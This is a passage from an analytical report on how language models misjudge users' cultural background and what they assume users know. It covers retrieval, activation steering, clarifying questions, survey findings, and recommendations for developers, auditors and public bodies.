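Retrieval gives a model extra text, from a database or a web search, before it answers. This supplies missing knowledge but only indirectly addresses the model's assumption about what the user knows. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues tested retrieval on small models of the time. They used a collection of cultural texts with three of the models and Google search with Gemini.

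Search helped on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in ten countries. Without it, Gemini chose Real Madrid as the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, but with search it chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee football club. Its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia rose from 60 to 74 percent. The database was less reliable, partly because it often lacked the relevant fact. About a fifth to a quarter of the entries in two of its four sources were about the United States.

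The researchers then had Gemini write stories set in each of the ten countries and recruited nine people from each culture to rate how culturally informed the stories were. Neither the database nor search changed the ratings significantly, partly because Gemini with search sometimes summarised its findings instead of telling a story, which the raters marked down. Still, the result matches the interview-script experiment, where web pages about a culture did not make GPT-4o write more like a local.

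Search also made Gemini more likely to stereotype. The test questions asked for the nationality of someone described only as, for example, "a fighter", and the only acceptable answer was that the model was unsure. Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it.

Pages about the Ethiopian Coffee football club usually explain it to outsiders, as the Wikipedia article about a Zambian ceremony does. A model that copies these pages will explain the club even to people in Addis Ababa who have supported it since childhood.

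### Steering a model's internal features

Developers with access to a model's internal state can directly push it towards a culture. The steering vectors in the Turkish and Bengali tests came from comparing prompts with and without a stated country. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built theirs from sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state into many features, most of which respond to one recognisable theme. One feature responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

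Khanuja and colleagues ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through each model and selected the features that best distinguished the countries. For each country, they took the average activity of these features and subtracted the average for the other countries. They added this difference to the model's internal state as it generated text.

One experiment compared steered answers to prompts that named no country with unsteered answers to prompts that did, for example by saying "I am from Thailand". Two language models judged each pair. For Gemma 2 9B, they rated the steered answer more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and the unsteered one in 24 percent, with the rest tied. When the prompt stated the country and the model was also steered, the answer won 55 percent of comparisons against stating the country alone.

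The benefit varied by country. For Thailand, steering without a stated country won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3. For Egypt, it won 5 and lost 11, but steering won 13 and lost 5 when the prompt also named Egypt. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Khanuja and colleagues set its strength for each country at the lowest level that scored higher than stating the country did. Nobody from the 22 countries judged the answers.

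Steering also made the answers refer to rarer things. The judges preferred the steered answer for rarity in 53 percent of comparisons and the ordinary one in 17 percent. Khanuja and colleagues count this as a success, since it shows that the models had knowledge they were not using. But it could worsen the problem of assumed familiarity, because even local readers are less likely to know rarer references, and a model steered to sound Thai may mention them without explanation.

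Holmov and colleagues found another side effect when they edited models' guesses about their users, including guesses about continent and education. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits changed the intended guess 78 percent of the time, but also changed other guesses 37 percent of the time on average. Nobody has tested whether changing a model's guess about a user's continent to Africa also lowers its guess about her schooling. If it does, the result could be the condescension that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

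A more basic limit of steering is that someone has to choose the country first. Steering can help a model apply an inference about the user, but not make one. It also cannot bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, argue that most current methods assume models already have the knowledge. They labelled the data that developers use at successive stages of training and found that explicit signs of culture decline sharply after the first stage. This fits the timing seen in the OLMo models, whose preferences changed most during fine-tuning. It also points to a form of coverage that developers rarely advertise, namely examples of good answers written for people in many places.

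### Asking the user or labelling the answer

When the relevant country is unclear, a model can ask the user. Wang and Suresh recommend this for questions about laws and public services, or else stating which country the answer covers. They cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules, and a British guide warning that chatbots apply foreign employment law and miss tribunal deadlines. In such cases, it is worth asking the user one short question to get an answer that applies.

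Explanations are different because an unneeded one does so little harm. This calculation uses the SAT example again, with the same figures for who writes in English and who knows the exam. If an unneeded explanation counts as 1 unit of harm and a missing one as 1.5, the average harm per user is as follows.

| What the model does | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Leaves the SAT unexplained for everyone | 0.86 |
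| Explains it to everyone | 0.43 |
| Asks for the country, then decides | 0.16, plus the cost of the question |

Asking saves about 0.26 units compared with explaining the SAT to everyone, so it is worthwhile only if answering a question bothers the user no more than about a quarter as much as reading "a US university entrance exam". Reading those words takes a second or two, while answering takes a whole turn, so a model should not ask just to decide whether to explain one term. But the answer stays useful for the rest of the conversation. If a question bothers the user as much as three unneeded explanations, asking becomes worthwhile once the answer has improved about a dozen such choices. A product that asks once and stores the answer could reach that number within a few days.

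Asking users about every uncertainty would exhaust them. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models to judge when a question is needed, with a second model playing the user. One of its examples is "When did the first harry potter come out?" The model might need to ask whether the user means the book or the film, and also "In which country?" A helpful person would probably give the British date for the book and the date for the film, and let the user choose. A simulated user is also more patient than a real one, who may leave instead of answering.

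Labelling an answer with the country it applies to avoids the extra turn for some users, but leaves it to those the answer doesn't fit. Suppose 100 people ask in English about unemployment insurance, 30 of them in the US. If the model asks each one for a country, all 100 have to reply. If it describes the American rules and says so, only the 70 outside the US have to write back. This is still better than an unmarked American answer, which those 70 might mistake for their own country's rules.

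In their test of everyday questions, Ceron and colleagues accept an American answer if the model identifies it as American. That rule is sensible for facts, but an answer can meet it and still assume knowledge the reader lacks. For example, "In the US, you could put this into a 401(k)" names the country but doesn't explain to a reader in Nairobi what a 401(k) is.

### What users say they run into

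Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 AI users in more than 22 countries. Cohere sells language models and has an interest in the conclusion. It recruited respondents through social media and research communities, and half of them work in technology or engineering, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general.

The complaints are more useful than the percentages. An Egyptian user asked in English for "the average cost of a wedding" and got figures that had nothing to do with Egypt. Better Arabic would not have helped, since the question was in English, but remembering the user's location or asking which country they meant would have. Another user asked in Kajkavian, a variety of Croatian, whether tram eleven was running and could not get an answer, yet found that a chatbot recognised several nicknames for a Toronto metro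 line. This failure looks more like missing local knowledge, which broader training or better search could supply.

Of the respondents whose main language was not English, 89.5 percent said they switched to another language when using AI, mostly because they expected better answers. This again hides a clue to their background from the model. Cohere also says that 67 percent expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture further, but that figure includes everyone who chose the midpoint of a five-point scale.

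### What developers, auditors and public bodies can do

Developers can start by changing the software around the model so that it no longer inserts a country without evidence and lets users see and correct their stored location. Two settings would be better than one, because the Indian engineer in Berlin needs an explanation of German tax rules that does not assume a German upbringing. "Where do you live?" and "Where did you go to school?" would cover most such cases, and answering could be optional.

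Instructions are easy to try but need testing for both kinds of error. Models chose units better when told to infer the user's background before answering, but fairness guidelines made them write as outsiders to every country. Building a regional model is not an easier fix, since the Indian models performed better on American culture than on Indian culture.

Written policies on localisation don't address what a model should explain. In *Our approach to localization*, OpenAI promises that localisation may change an answer's language or tone but not the substance or balance of its facts. This guards against telling different countries different versions of history, but it doesn't cover explanations, because explaining a term changes neither the tone nor the facts. A company could also commit to explaining terms that many readers of an answer are unlikely to know, and publish how often its models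 do so.

Auditors should ask each question twice, first without naming a country and then with the country stated, to separate a wrong guess from missing knowledge. The questions Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote, such as "What are the days of the weekend?", are a good model. Their set also includes control questions, which have the same answer for all speakers of a language. *MAPLE* (2026), a project on training models with metadata about their texts, also has multiple-choice questions drawn from English-language news. Their correct answers differ by place, and the language doesn't reveal which place is meant.

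An audit should use more than one clue to the user's background. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes the problem in its title, and an auditor who varied only names might reach a different conclusion from one who varied currencies or spelling. Auditors should also ask each question several times. Chen and colleagues found that models given repeated attempts sometimes answer a cultural question correctly by luck, without stable knowledge of the answer. People should check at least part of the scoring, because a judge model may share the assumptions being audited. Wang and Suresh used human annotators for this reason.

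A direct audit of assumed familiarity would show people from several countries the answers to their own questions and ask them to mark each term they needed explained and each explanation they did not need. It should report both error rates for every group, as well as the difference between groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15 and 25 percent, the audit would need about 250 independent judgements from each group. It would need more if each person judged many terms, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

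Public bodies are in a better position than most developers, because a city or tax office that runs a chatbot already knows which country's rules apply. It can write them into the instructions so that the model doesn't have to infer them. But it doesn't know whether a reader has lived there for years or arrived last month, so a tax office's chatbot should explain a W-2 or a *Steuerklasse* even though most residents would recognise the term. Before buying such a system, the office could test it separately on newcomers and long-term residents and set an error limit for each group.

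Governments could also pay for data that no company has much reason to collect alone. National surveys measure what people think about marriage and democracy, but seldom whether they have heard of the SAT, a 401(k) or jollof rice. A survey of a few hundred such terms in thirty countries would need repeating every few years, but it would give developers real figures in place of guesses and give auditors data to check the models against.
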